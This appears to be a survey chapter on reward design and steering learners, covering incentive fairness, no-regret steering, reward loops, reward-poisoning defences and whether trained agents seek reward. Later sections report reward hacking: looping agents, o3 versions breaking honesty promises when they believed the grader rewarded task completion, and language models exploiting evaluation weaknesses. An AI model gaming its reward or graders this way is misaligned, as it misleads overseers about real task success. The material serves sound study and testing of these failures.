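The ideal reward for a movement of the robot's arm is −0.01 × (d² + m²), where d is the arm's distance from the target before it moves and m is the length of the movement, both in millimetres. A 10 mm movement from 30 mm away therefore gets −10 whether it goes towards the target or away from it. The robot works out by planning that moving closer will lead to better rewards later. In one training example, the arm reaches the target in a single large movement and gets the lowest reward of all, because the formula penalises large movements to keep the motion smooth. Someone who uses rewards to praise or criticise individual actions would rate both examples wrongly.

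Sun and colleagues randomly split 20 people evenly into a guided group and a control group. Everyone first took two tests, rating examples for reaching a point and for reaching a line. They then practised the point task in five stages, starting with how distance should affect the reward and ending with random examples. During practice, only the guided group saw the ideal reward beside their own. Finally, both groups repeated the two tests without guidance.

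| Change in the guided group | Reaching a point (practised) | Reaching a line (not practised) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the rewards people gave | 83% lower | 64% lower |
| Error in the robot's path | 89% lower | 70% lower, not significant (p = 0.27) |

The control group didn't improve significantly on either task. Guidance helped people give better rewards on the point task, and the robot performed better as a result. The evidence is weaker for the line task. The abstract presents the 70% improvement as a main result, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in a group of ten. Sun and colleagues suggest that path error is a poor measure on this task because several policies earn the same total reward.

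The improvement in the rewards for the line is better supported, but probably less certain than it looks. Its p-value is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, far smaller than the Wilcoxon test used could give with ten people. The analysis must have treated each person's eight ratings as separate observations, although ratings from the same person are likely to share errors.

Ten more people were trained to teach the point task by demonstration, showing the robot which movement to make from each position. The robot copied these movements and at first followed a more accurate path than robots that had learned from rewards, for up to 2.8 seconds on the point task and 0.7 seconds on the line. Over longer runs, the robots that had learned from rewards were more accurate.

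## Steering several learners at once

Solving a separate problem for each learner works only if the learners act independently and don't care how the teacher treats the others. In practice, learners may compare their incentives, and one learner's best action may depend on what another does.

### Incentives that nobody envies

Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents*, study learners that act in separate copies of the same world. The learners can differ in their rewards and discount factors, but the teacher wants all of them to follow the same target policy. As in the fixed-target program, each learner's target action must have the highest Q value by a margin. The teacher minimises the sum of the learners' modification costs, subject to one of three fairness conditions:

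- Under weak envy-freeness, no learner that follows the target policy would be better off with another learner's incentives.
- Under envy-freeness, no learner would be better off with another's incentives even if it could then switch to any other policy.
- Under strong envy-freeness, all learners face identical incentives.

Suppose parents want both their children to do their homework. Skipping it is worth 0 to each child, while doing it is worth −1 to Anna and 1 to Ben. If homework must beat skipping by a margin of 1, Ben needs no incentive, but the parents have to raise the value of homework relative to skipping by 2 for Anna. The smallest change that does this is to add 1 to her reward for homework and take 1 off her reward for skipping it. Ben would then see Anna get a bonus for homework that he does without one.

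| Fairness condition | Change for Anna (homework, skipping) | Change for Ben (homework, skipping) | Total modification cost | Total with bonuses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Weak envy-freeness | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 2.00 | 4 |
| Envy-freeness | +0.67, −1.33 | +0.67, −0.33 | 2.24 | 4 |
| Strong envy-freeness | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 2.83 | 4 |

Weak envy-freeness allows the parents to drop Anna's bonus and penalise her for skipping homework instead, so neither child gets anything extra for doing it. But Anna would still prefer Ben's terms, because she could skip without a penalty. Full envy-freeness requires the parents to penalise Ben for skipping too, although he never meant to skip. Fairness raises the modification cost here, but it does not always raise the payments. The weakly envy-free solution pays neither child, while the solution with no fairness condition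 pays Anna 1.

All three conditions are linear in the changed rewards, so solving a convex program still finds the fair solution that changes the rewards least. An envy-free solution can also help a teacher who knows what kinds of learner exist but can't tell which learner is which kind. The teacher can publish the list of incentives and let each learner choose, since no learner gains by choosing incentives meant for another.

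### When fairness is impossible, and what it costs

If the teacher can impose penalties, it can always achieve even strong envy-freeness. It threatens every learner with the same penalty for leaving the target policy, one larger than anything a learner could gain afterwards. With bonuses alone, even weak envy-freeness may be impossible.

Gan and colleagues prove this with two learners that have the same rewards but different discount factors, 0.9 and 0.5. Each starts in state X or state Y with equal probability, and earns a reward of 1 whenever it moves from one to the other. The target policy is to stay in X forever and to leave Y for a final state where nothing more happens. Neither target action has a reward by default, so the teacher offers a bonus x for each step the learner stays in X and a bonus y for leaving Y for the final state.

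If we ignore the margin, the patient learner will leave Y only if y is at least 9x + 1, because it could otherwise move to X and collect x forever. The impatient learner will stay in X only if y is at most 4x − 2, because it could otherwise move to Y and collect y. The smallest bonuses that work are x = 1 and y = 10 for the patient learner, and x = 1 and y = 2 for the impatient one.

The impatient learner now envies the patient learner's bonus of 10 for leaving Y. If the teacher matches it, the impatient learner's bonus for staying in X must rise to at least 3, which the patient learner will envy. Raising the patient learner's bonus for staying in X to 3 then requires a bonus of at least 28 for leaving Y. Gan and colleagues prove that no pair of offers ends this escalation.

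The problem disappears if all the learners have the same discount factor. The teacher can then give everyone the same large bonus at every step for following the target. When the target leads to a final state, the teacher gives a one-time reward equal to the discounted total of the bonuses the learner would have received by continuing forever. The size of this reward depends on the discount factor. It would be nine times the bonus for the patient learner above, but only equal to the bonus for the impatient one.

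The price of fairness is the lowest cost with a fairness condition divided by the lowest cost without one. For Anna and Ben, it is 1.41, 1.58 and 2 under the three conditions when the parents can use both bonuses and cuts. Gan and colleagues work out how fast the price of fairness can grow in the worst case, with n learners, m state-action pairs and an upper limit λ on 1/(1 − γ).

| What the teacher may use | Weak envy-freeness | Envy-freeness or strong envy-freeness |
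|---|---|---|
| Bonuses and penalties | λ√m | λn√m |
| Bonuses only, same discount factor | λn√m | λ²n√m |

When penalties are available, the teacher can satisfy the weak condition by scaling each learner's penalties to the cost of teaching that learner, so n has no effect. Under the stronger conditions, one learner that is costly to teach can force the teacher to penalise everyone heavily. The discount factor can matter even more. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies λ by ten, which multiplies the worst-case price by a hundred for a teacher who needs envy-freeness and can offer only bonuses.

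### Learners that affect one another

Anna's reward doesn't depend on what Ben does, but in a stag hunt, where two learners each choose to hunt or gather, each learner's reward depends on both choices. In Huang and colleagues' version, each learner gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4.

The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both learners hunt and one where both gather, meaning that neither learner gains by changing its action alone. If its partner hunts with probability p, a learner's expected payoff is 5p from hunting and 2 + 2p from gathering, so it should hunt only if p exceeds 2/3. If both learners start by hunting half the time, they will therefore drift towards gathering. A bonus of more than 0.5 for hunting reverses the drift, and the teacher can withdraw it once both hunt more than two-thirds of the time.

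Huang and colleagues' learners are Markovian: their next policy depends only on their current policy and the rewards they now face. This fits evidence that people overweight recent experience. In the main example, a learner multiplies the probability of each action by exp(α · A), where α is the learning rate and A is how much better the action is than the learner's current average. The learner then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

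Some strategy brings these learners as close as the teacher likes to the best outcome, provided that every action starts with a positive probability and the teacher has enough time and can make large enough payments. The best outcome needn't be an equilibrium, because only the final policies count.

The steering gap is how far those final policies fall short of the teacher's best possible result, and the steering cost is the expected total of the payments along the way. The teacher may not know the learning rule, but has a finite list of candidates and a simulator for each. It therefore averages the weighted objective described earlier over the list:

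maximise the average over candidates of [β · (value of the final policies) − (total payments)].

The real learners can't be reset, so the teacher has only one attempt. Its payments may depend on everything it has observed, which lets it work out the learning rule while it steers.

### Misjudging how fast the learners learn

To test this, Huang and colleagues gave the stag-hunt learners a learning rate that varied randomly around a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0. They trained one strategy for each mean and an adaptive one that updated its estimate of which mean was correct. Each strategy had 500 steps, and a run counted as a success if the final steering gap was at most 0.01.

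| Strategy | Slow learners (0.7): success, cost | Fast learners (1.0): success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes slow | 99%, 10.6 | 100%, 8.2 |
| Assumes fast | 13%, 7.6 | 100%, 5.6 |
| Adaptive | 87%, 10.5 | 99%, 6.1 |

When the learners are slow, the strategy that assumes they are fast spends 28% less but nearly always misses the target. When they are fast, the strategy that assumes they are slow is safer but costs 46% more than necessary. If both means are equally likely, the adaptive strategy costs 8.3 on average and succeeds 93% of the time, while always assuming slow learners costs 9.4 and almost never fails. A teacher who cares mainly about success would therefore do better to assume the learners are slow, although Huang and colleagues describe the adaptive strategy as almost always successful.

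They also tried the stag hunt on a three-by-three grid, where two learners start in opposite corners and the stag and the hares occupy the other two. Reaching the stag together earns each learner 0.25. Reaching the hares together earns each 0.1, and a learner that reaches them alone earns 0.2. After each catch the learners return to their corners, so in 16 steps they can reach the stag up to eight times, for a combined reward of 4.0. They can earn at most 1.6 from hares.

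The learners in the grid used neural networks with thousands of parameters, and the teacher saw only their recent movements. They settled on hunting hares without payments but hunted the stag when the teacher used a trained steering strategy.

The adaptive method is impractical when the list of candidate rules is long. The teacher can instead identify the learners' rules first, then steer as if its best guess were correct. In a test with ten learners, some slowed their learning when payments rose above a threshold, so that they could collect for longer. Each had one of three possible thresholds, including an infinite one for learners that never slowed down, which gave 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The teacher first had to make offers large enough to reveal who would slow down. A strategy trained to do this identified the learners' thresholds almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random offers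 took more than 300. The teacher then steered nearly as well as one who had known the thresholds from the start.

### Temporary and lasting payments

A teacher who cares about behaviour throughout a long run needs more than a good final policy. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) assume only that the learners have no regret, measured against the best fixed choice.

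The method works like insurance. In the stag hunt, the teacher promises a payment of 2 to any learner that hunts while its partner gathers, plus a small bonus α for hunting in any case. Hunting is then better than gathering by at least α, whatever the partner does. Once both learners hunt, the teacher no longer owes the 2 and pays each learner only α.

Suppose each learner's regret, its total shortfall after T rounds, is at most √T. A learner loses at least α each time it gathers, so it can gather in at most √T/α rounds.

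| Rounds | Bonus α | Largest share of rounds spent gathering | Largest average payment per learner | Largest total payment per learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.03 | 3 million |

The average payment approaches zero as the run gets longer, but the total keeps growing. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that, in general, no fixed total is enough to steer no-regret learners. Learners in a worse equilibrium can stay there whenever the current payments leave it stable, and collect the teacher's money whenever the payments make it unstable. They would use up any fixed budget this way with very little regret.

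A target that is not an equilibrium needs lasting payments, so the average payment can't shrink to zero. Suppose the teacher wants one stag-hunt learner to hunt and the other to gather. The hunter gets 0 but could get 2 by gathering, and the gatherer gets 4 but could get 5 by hunting. The teacher therefore has to pay the hunter 2 and the gatherer 1 in every round. If the average payments fell below these amounts, the learners' regret would grow in proportion to time, so no-regret learners would change their behaviour.

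Giving the learners information as well as money doesn't remove this need in general. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, prove this for games in which the teacher knows something about the rewards that the learners don't.

Lasting payments may still be worthwhile. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the teacher maximises the value of the outcome minus the payments. In the stag hunt, this teacher would pay the 3 per round if having one hunter were worth 4 more than having two, but not if it were worth only 2 more.

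The teacher doesn't need to know the learners' rewards in advance. It can learn about them by repeatedly shifting payments away from the actions that a learner favours. On average, the payments approach the point where all actions are equally attractive, so the differences between payments reveal the differences in the learner's own rewards. Raising a payment until the learner switches would be unreliable, because a no-regret learner also responds to past payments. Using the first method, the teacher's average net value falls short of the best achievable by an amount that shrinks as T^(−1/4).

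*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several stages, where the teacher sees only what happened, not what the players would have done in situations that didn't arise. The teacher recommends actions and steers the players towards the equilibrium it values most. The gap again shrinks as T^(−1/4), but the average payment shrinks only as T^(−1/8), so reducing that bound to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds. The method also assumes that players learn separately under each signal the teacher sends and start afresh when a signal is new, but people might well carry over what they learned under an earlier one.

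### Large populations

Planning for every learner individually becomes impractical in a large population. A mean-field game instead describes the population by the share of learners in each state taking each action. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* studies such games with learners that have low regret over every stretch of time. This requirement matters because the teacher may change the target, and learners with low regret only over the whole run could fail to respond to the new target for a long time if they had done well earlier.

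If the learners have no rewards of their own, both the total steering gap and the total cost can grow more slowly than time. Suppose the teacher wants 80% of a population to choose option A and 20% to choose B, but the current split is even. The payment for each option is its target share minus its current share, plus the largest absolute difference between any option's target and current shares, which keeps payments from being negative. The teacher therefore pays 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for A and −0.3 + 0.3 = 0 for B. The payment for A falls to 0.2 when its share reaches 70%, and to zero at 80%.

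For standard learners, the bounds on both totals grow as T^(3/4), where T is the length of the run. If a run is 16 times as long, the bounds on the totals are eight times as large, so the bounds on the averages halve.

The same rate holds, apart from logarithmic factors, when the teacher doesn't know the transition probabilities and so can't tell which population shares are possible. The teacher aims for the policy that is best under the most favourable transitions that fit the data. It changes this target only when the number of observations of some state-action pair at some step has doubled, because the learners must adapt to each new target.

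When learners have their own rewards, the method first cancels them by topping up every option to the highest possible reward. Suppose drivers value one road at 3 and another at 1, and the teacher wants 80% of them on the second. Paying drivers 2 to take the second road makes the two equally attractive and costs an average of 1.6 per driver per round, so the total cost grows in proportion to time. The theorem guarantees only that the cost above this baseline grows more slowly.

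The baseline can also be wasteful. In a large population playing the stag hunt, everyone gathering is stable without payments, but the method would still raise each gatherer's reward from 2 to 5, costing 3 per learner per round. The paper acknowledges that other ways of offsetting the learners' rewards may be cheaper.

### Adding fairness or accepting a gap

In exact teaching, requiring fairness keeps the computation easy and, if penalties are available, never makes a target unreachable. But fairness can be harder to justify when learners affect one another. In the one-hunter arrangement, the gatherer receives a total of 5, including a payment of 1, while the hunter receives only a payment of 2. Gan and colleagues' conditions compare incentives, not overall rewards, so by that standard the gatherer envies the hunter. Raising the gatherer's payment to 2 would remove the envy but increase the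 lasting cost from 3 to 4 per round and widen the gap between their overall rewards.

How much a teacher saves by accepting a shortfall depends on why the payments are needed. In the two-road example, settling for 60% of drivers on the second road instead of 80% saves 0.4 per driver each round, because the teacher pays fewer people. With the stag-hunt insurance, aiming lower can cost more. Over 10,000 rounds, halving α to 0.05 lets each learner gather in up to 20% of rounds instead of 10%. The limit on the average payment rises from 0.3 to 0.45, because the teacher may have to compensate hunters twice as often.

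## Testing whether the taught behaviour holds

All the guarantees so far depend on a model of the learner and its world. If the model is wrong, rewards that meet every condition can still produce the wrong behaviour. The teacher may not notice, because the learner may behave well in the situations the teacher had in mind. The teacher can find some of these failures by calculation before the learner receives the changed rewards, but others show up only in trials.

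### A learner less exact than the margin assumes

In the one-state example, where actions a, b and c have rewards of 10, 9 and 4, forcing b with a margin of 1 puts its reward 1 above a's. If the learner is indifferent to losses of up to 1.5, it may still choose a. If the target is c, a and b both end up 1 below it, so the learner may choose any of the three. A margin of 2 prevents this in both cases, but increases the size of the reward change from 1.41 to 2.12 for b and from 5.35 to 6.16 for c.

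A few trials may not reveal that the learner is indifferent between a and b. A learner that picks between them at random has only about one chance in a thousand of choosing b ten times in a row, but one that chooses b out of habit could do so through a long series of trials and later switch to a. It is safer for the teacher to measure the indifference directly by offering two actions that differ only in reward, varying the gap, and noting the largest gap at which the learner still sometimes takes the worse one. The margin should be larger than that gap.

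For some learners, no margin is large enough to prevent every mistake. Rabinovich and colleagues' learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(τ · Q). If τ is 1, it would choose action *a* 27% of the time with a margin of 1 and 12% of the time with a margin of 2. Reducing this to 1% requires a margin of about 4.6, which has a cost of 3.96. For such a learner, the teacher has to choose an acceptable error rate first and calculate the margin from it.

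### States the teacher never tested

The bonus of 0.5 for waiting at school keeps the child there only until something moves him. Of the 14 squares other than school and home, he comes back from only the two directly below the school. A bonus of 1.9 brings him back from all 14 but raises the payment cost from 1.67 to 6.33.

In this case the parents could calculate what the child would do elsewhere, but that isn't possible when the learner has picked up a different rule from the one the teacher meant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The two rules produce the same behaviour as long as running to the right leads to the coin, so a tester has to put the coin somewhere else to tell them apart.

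Paying the child for each step he takes back towards school would not bring him back from the park, whatever the size of the payment. It seems cheaper than raising the waiting bonus only because the parents would expect to pay just after a disturbance. If the payment is below 0.7, he stays in the park. If it is higher, he steps onto the road square next to the park, collects the payment, and steps back into the park to do it again. Above about 0.74, he even leaves school by choice to do this. The parents could avoid the problem by paying only when someone else took him away, but they would have to know when that had happened.

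### Collecting the same reward again and again

A payment on a square can create the same kind of loop. Suppose a child starts in the top-left corner of a two-by-two grid, and his home is in the bottom-right. Reaching home is worth 2 to him, but only the first time. His parents want him to go by the top-right square, which has a pedestrian crossing, so they pay him p each time he steps onto it. Both routes take two steps, so any positive payment makes him prefer the crossing.

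Once he is there, going home is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If he instead steps back and returns to the crossing forever, he collects p every second step, which is worth

0.49p + 0.49²p + … = 0.49p/(1 − 0.49) = 0.96p.

He therefore goes home if p is below 1.46 and never gets there if it is above. Paying more than necessary isn't a safety margin here. The limit also falls quickly as the learner becomes more patient:

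| Discount factor | Largest payment that still lets him go home |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recall two experiments. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course learned to drive in circles and hit the same ones repeatedly without finishing the lap. Another agent, which had to steer a bicycle to a goal and was rewarded for getting closer, learned to circle the goal. Both agents kept accumulating reward without completing the task, so a teacher who records only the reward would mistake this for success.

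The programs for a fixed target rule out such loops because they require the target to beat every alternative, including going in circles. Loops are more likely when someone sets the rewards by hand or leaves a possible move out of the model. A teacher can also reward only the first visit, if the learner can tell whether it has already received the reward. A penalty for leaving the crossing could cancel the child's reward for entering it, but this would be potential-based shaping, which can't change his choice of route.

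### Means treated as ends

Loops can also arise when a reward function treats a step towards the goal as valuable in itself. Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show how small this error can be. The learner gets nothing in the common state, loses 1 in the middle state, and gets a large reward M in the goal state. In the common and middle states, it can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds only with small probability ε and leads to the middle state. Moving from the middle state always leads to the goal, and from the goal the learner always returns to the common state.

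If M is 20 and ε is 0.02, a learner that always tries to move spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, then one in the middle and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 52 steps, or 0.37 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of 1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress.

| What the learner does | Average true reward | Average reward as written |
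|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the middle state | −1 | 1 |

The learner now stays in the middle state forever, the worst possible behaviour under the true rewards. Only one entry was wrong, and it was off by 2, when the rewards go up to 20.

This happens only if the goal is hard to reach again. If ε were 0.1, always moving would earn 1.75 per step under the written rewards, and the learner would keep moving. With these rewards, the behaviour changes when ε falls below 1/19. If the error were less than 1, the middle state would still look worse than the common state, and the learner would not stay there.

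If no state's reward is wrong by more than δ, the learner's policy can fall short of the best average reward by at most 2δ, because the error can make the chosen policy look better by at most δ and the best policy look worse by at most δ. Here the limit is 4 and the actual shortfall is 1.37, but the best average reward is only 0.37. An error that is small compared with the largest reward can be large compared with what the learner earns per step, so it can cause a large error in behaviour.

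Marklund and colleagues also prove a more general result for this world, covering reward functions that mix each state's true reward with its value. A state's value is how much more than the average the learner can expect to earn from that state onward. For any fixed share of value in the mix, however small, the learner gets stuck in the middle state if M is large enough and ε small enough. With M at 20 and ε at 0.02, a share of just over 7% is enough for this to happen.

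Such mixtures can arise when a designer infers rewards from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste, or may dislike it but want to stay healthy. A common method of reward learning assumes that choices depend only on immediate rewards. If people compare single steps but also consider the future, the method returns the value of each state instead of its reward. In the three-state world with ε at 0.02, the learner then gets stuck for any M above about 1.02. People who give rewards directly can make a similar mistake, as they did in the trail experiment, where rewarding progress created loops.

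The theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for later work. They point to a similar case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent that had learned its reward function from human feedback had to use a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A teacher can look for this problem by listing the states where the learner spends most of its time and checking what each is worth if nothing follows it.

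### A learner that distrusts its rewards

An attacker can use the same methods as a well-meaning teacher, so a learner may have good reason to doubt its rewards. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a learner for cases where an attacker may have changed its rewards as little as possible to force a policy. The learner doesn't know the original rewards, but it can narrow them down. The smallest possible change leaves every rival policy that the attacker had to overcome scoring below the target policy by exactly the margin the attacker required.

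The learner looks for other policies at this distance, since any of them may have been better than the target under the original rewards. It then chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed score across all the original rewards that are still possible. This requires only a linear program, but the method assumes that every policy visits every state.

After a teacher has forced b in the one-state example, the learner sees rewards of 9 for a, 10 for b and 4 for c. Because a is exactly 1 below b, the original rewards may have been 9 + x for a and 10 − x for b, where x is zero or any positive number. If the learner chose b more often than a, a large x would make its average true reward very low. It therefore takes a and b half the time each, which gives it an average of 9.5 whatever x is. If the teacher had forced c, the learner would take each action a third of the time.

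The defended learner scores 9.5 under the true rewards, compared with 9 for a learner that takes the rewards it sees at face value and 10 for one that knows the original rewards. Banihashem and colleagues also tested the defence in a nine-state navigation world, where the best policy scores 0.45 and the attacker's target scores −0.26. The defended learner did much better than the target as long as it assumed a margin at least as large as the attacker's. Random noise in the rewards weakened the defence because the rivals were no longer at exactly the same distance. The guarantee covers only the learner's own worst case, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that in some worlds the learner would have done better by following the target.

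The learner can't tell an honest teacher from an attacker. If the rewards had been 9, 10 and 4 from the start, it would still split its choices between a and b, and earn 0.5 less on average than if it always chose b. A teacher who changed the rewards because b really is the better action would also get the learner to choose b only half the time.

The learner follows the target completely if the margin is larger than any it suspects. If it suspects margins of up to 2, the effort needed to teach b rises from 1.41 to a little more than 2.12, for both an honest teacher and an attacker. The defence therefore makes all teaching by reward take more effort, and protects the learner only from attackers who can't or won't make that extra effort.

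A learner has no reason to distrust payments that it really receives, such as a bonus that a child has already spent. Teachers should expect distrust when they instead alter the reward data or the description of the world that the learner plans from.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

The standard model assumes that the learner maximises reward, but neural networks trained by reinforcement learning may not. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes these networks without becoming their goal.

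In the training methods Turner discusses, reward is a number that the algorithm uses to adjust the network. The adjustment makes the computations behind a rewarded action more likely to run again in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever made the robot recognise the rubbish and carry it to the bin. If the robot later finds out about the button, it could press it, but nothing in its training has strengthened a wish to do so. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it would change the robot into one that no longer collects rubbish.

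Turner argues that selecting for networks that get a lot of reward need not produce networks that seek reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't try to maximise their number of descendants.

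Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, gives an example of the same gap between reward and motivation. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be highly rewarding. They plan using what they have learned to value, and the reward can change those values only after they have tried the drug. A teacher has the same difficulty with a learner that never tries the target action.

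The case for reward-seeking is stronger for language models. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already represent reward in ways that further training can strengthen. Turner accepts this in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that pursues the reward signal for its own sake. He says that models that exploit flaws in a test are usually finding unintended solutions to the task rather than trying to control the signal. Some commenters on the essay doubt that this distinction matters much in practice, because a model that does whatever counts as solving the task is already closer to pursuing reward than to doing what people want.

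Watching a model during training may not be enough to tell whether the taught behaviour will hold. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out that a desire for reward, a collection of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all lead to highly rewarded behaviour. To tell them apart, a tester needs situations in which they lead to different actions.

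Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such situations by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. They used training instead of telling the model directly because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test.

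Højmark and colleagues compared an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities and without safety training. Both versions did coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often each broke its promise, over about 300 runs per condition.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
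|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 other coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader over users or developers more often as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied. The rates come from unfinished versions of one model, so they don't apply to released products.

The results also don't refute Turner. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The promise-breaking model still completed its task, so the experiment doesn't show that it would choose reward over the task. The practical lesson for a teacher, however, is that the later version behaved much more like the standard model of the learner, which follows the reward it expects, and that its honesty depended on the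 grader rewarding honesty.

Changing the environment can help even when the motive is unknown. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models tasks that they could solve honestly or by exploiting a weakness in the evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a weakness in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share a base model, but R1-Zero received much more reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. Removing simple weaknesses from the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without lowering the task success rate.

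### Checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, and a teacher who fails one should correct the rewards before going on.

1. Compute the best policy under the changed rewards from every state, including those the learner shouldn't reach. Follow it for long enough to expose any loop.
2. Score that policy by what the teacher actually wants, leaving out all incentives. Estimate how wrong the teacher's own reward function could be, and compare twice that error with the average reward per step.
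3. Find the best unacceptable policy under the changed rewards. It must fall short of the best policy by more than the learner is willing to lose.
4. Run the real learner from its usual starting point, and record its reward separately from the result the teacher wants. If the reward rises while the result doesn't, look for a loop or an intermediate step with too high a reward. Even 300 independent runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.
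5. Move the learner to states it rarely visits, and rearrange features that always appeared together in training, such as the coin and the right-hand end of the level.
6. Change what the learner expects to be rewarded for while keeping the wanted behaviour the same. If its behaviour follows the reward, the teaching will last only as long as the learner expects the right rewards. If it divides its choices evenly between the target and a close rival, it may be defending itself.
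7. After removing a weakness, repeat the checks from the beginning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, recommends reporting the number of independent runs, what the model could see of the tests or scoring code, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.
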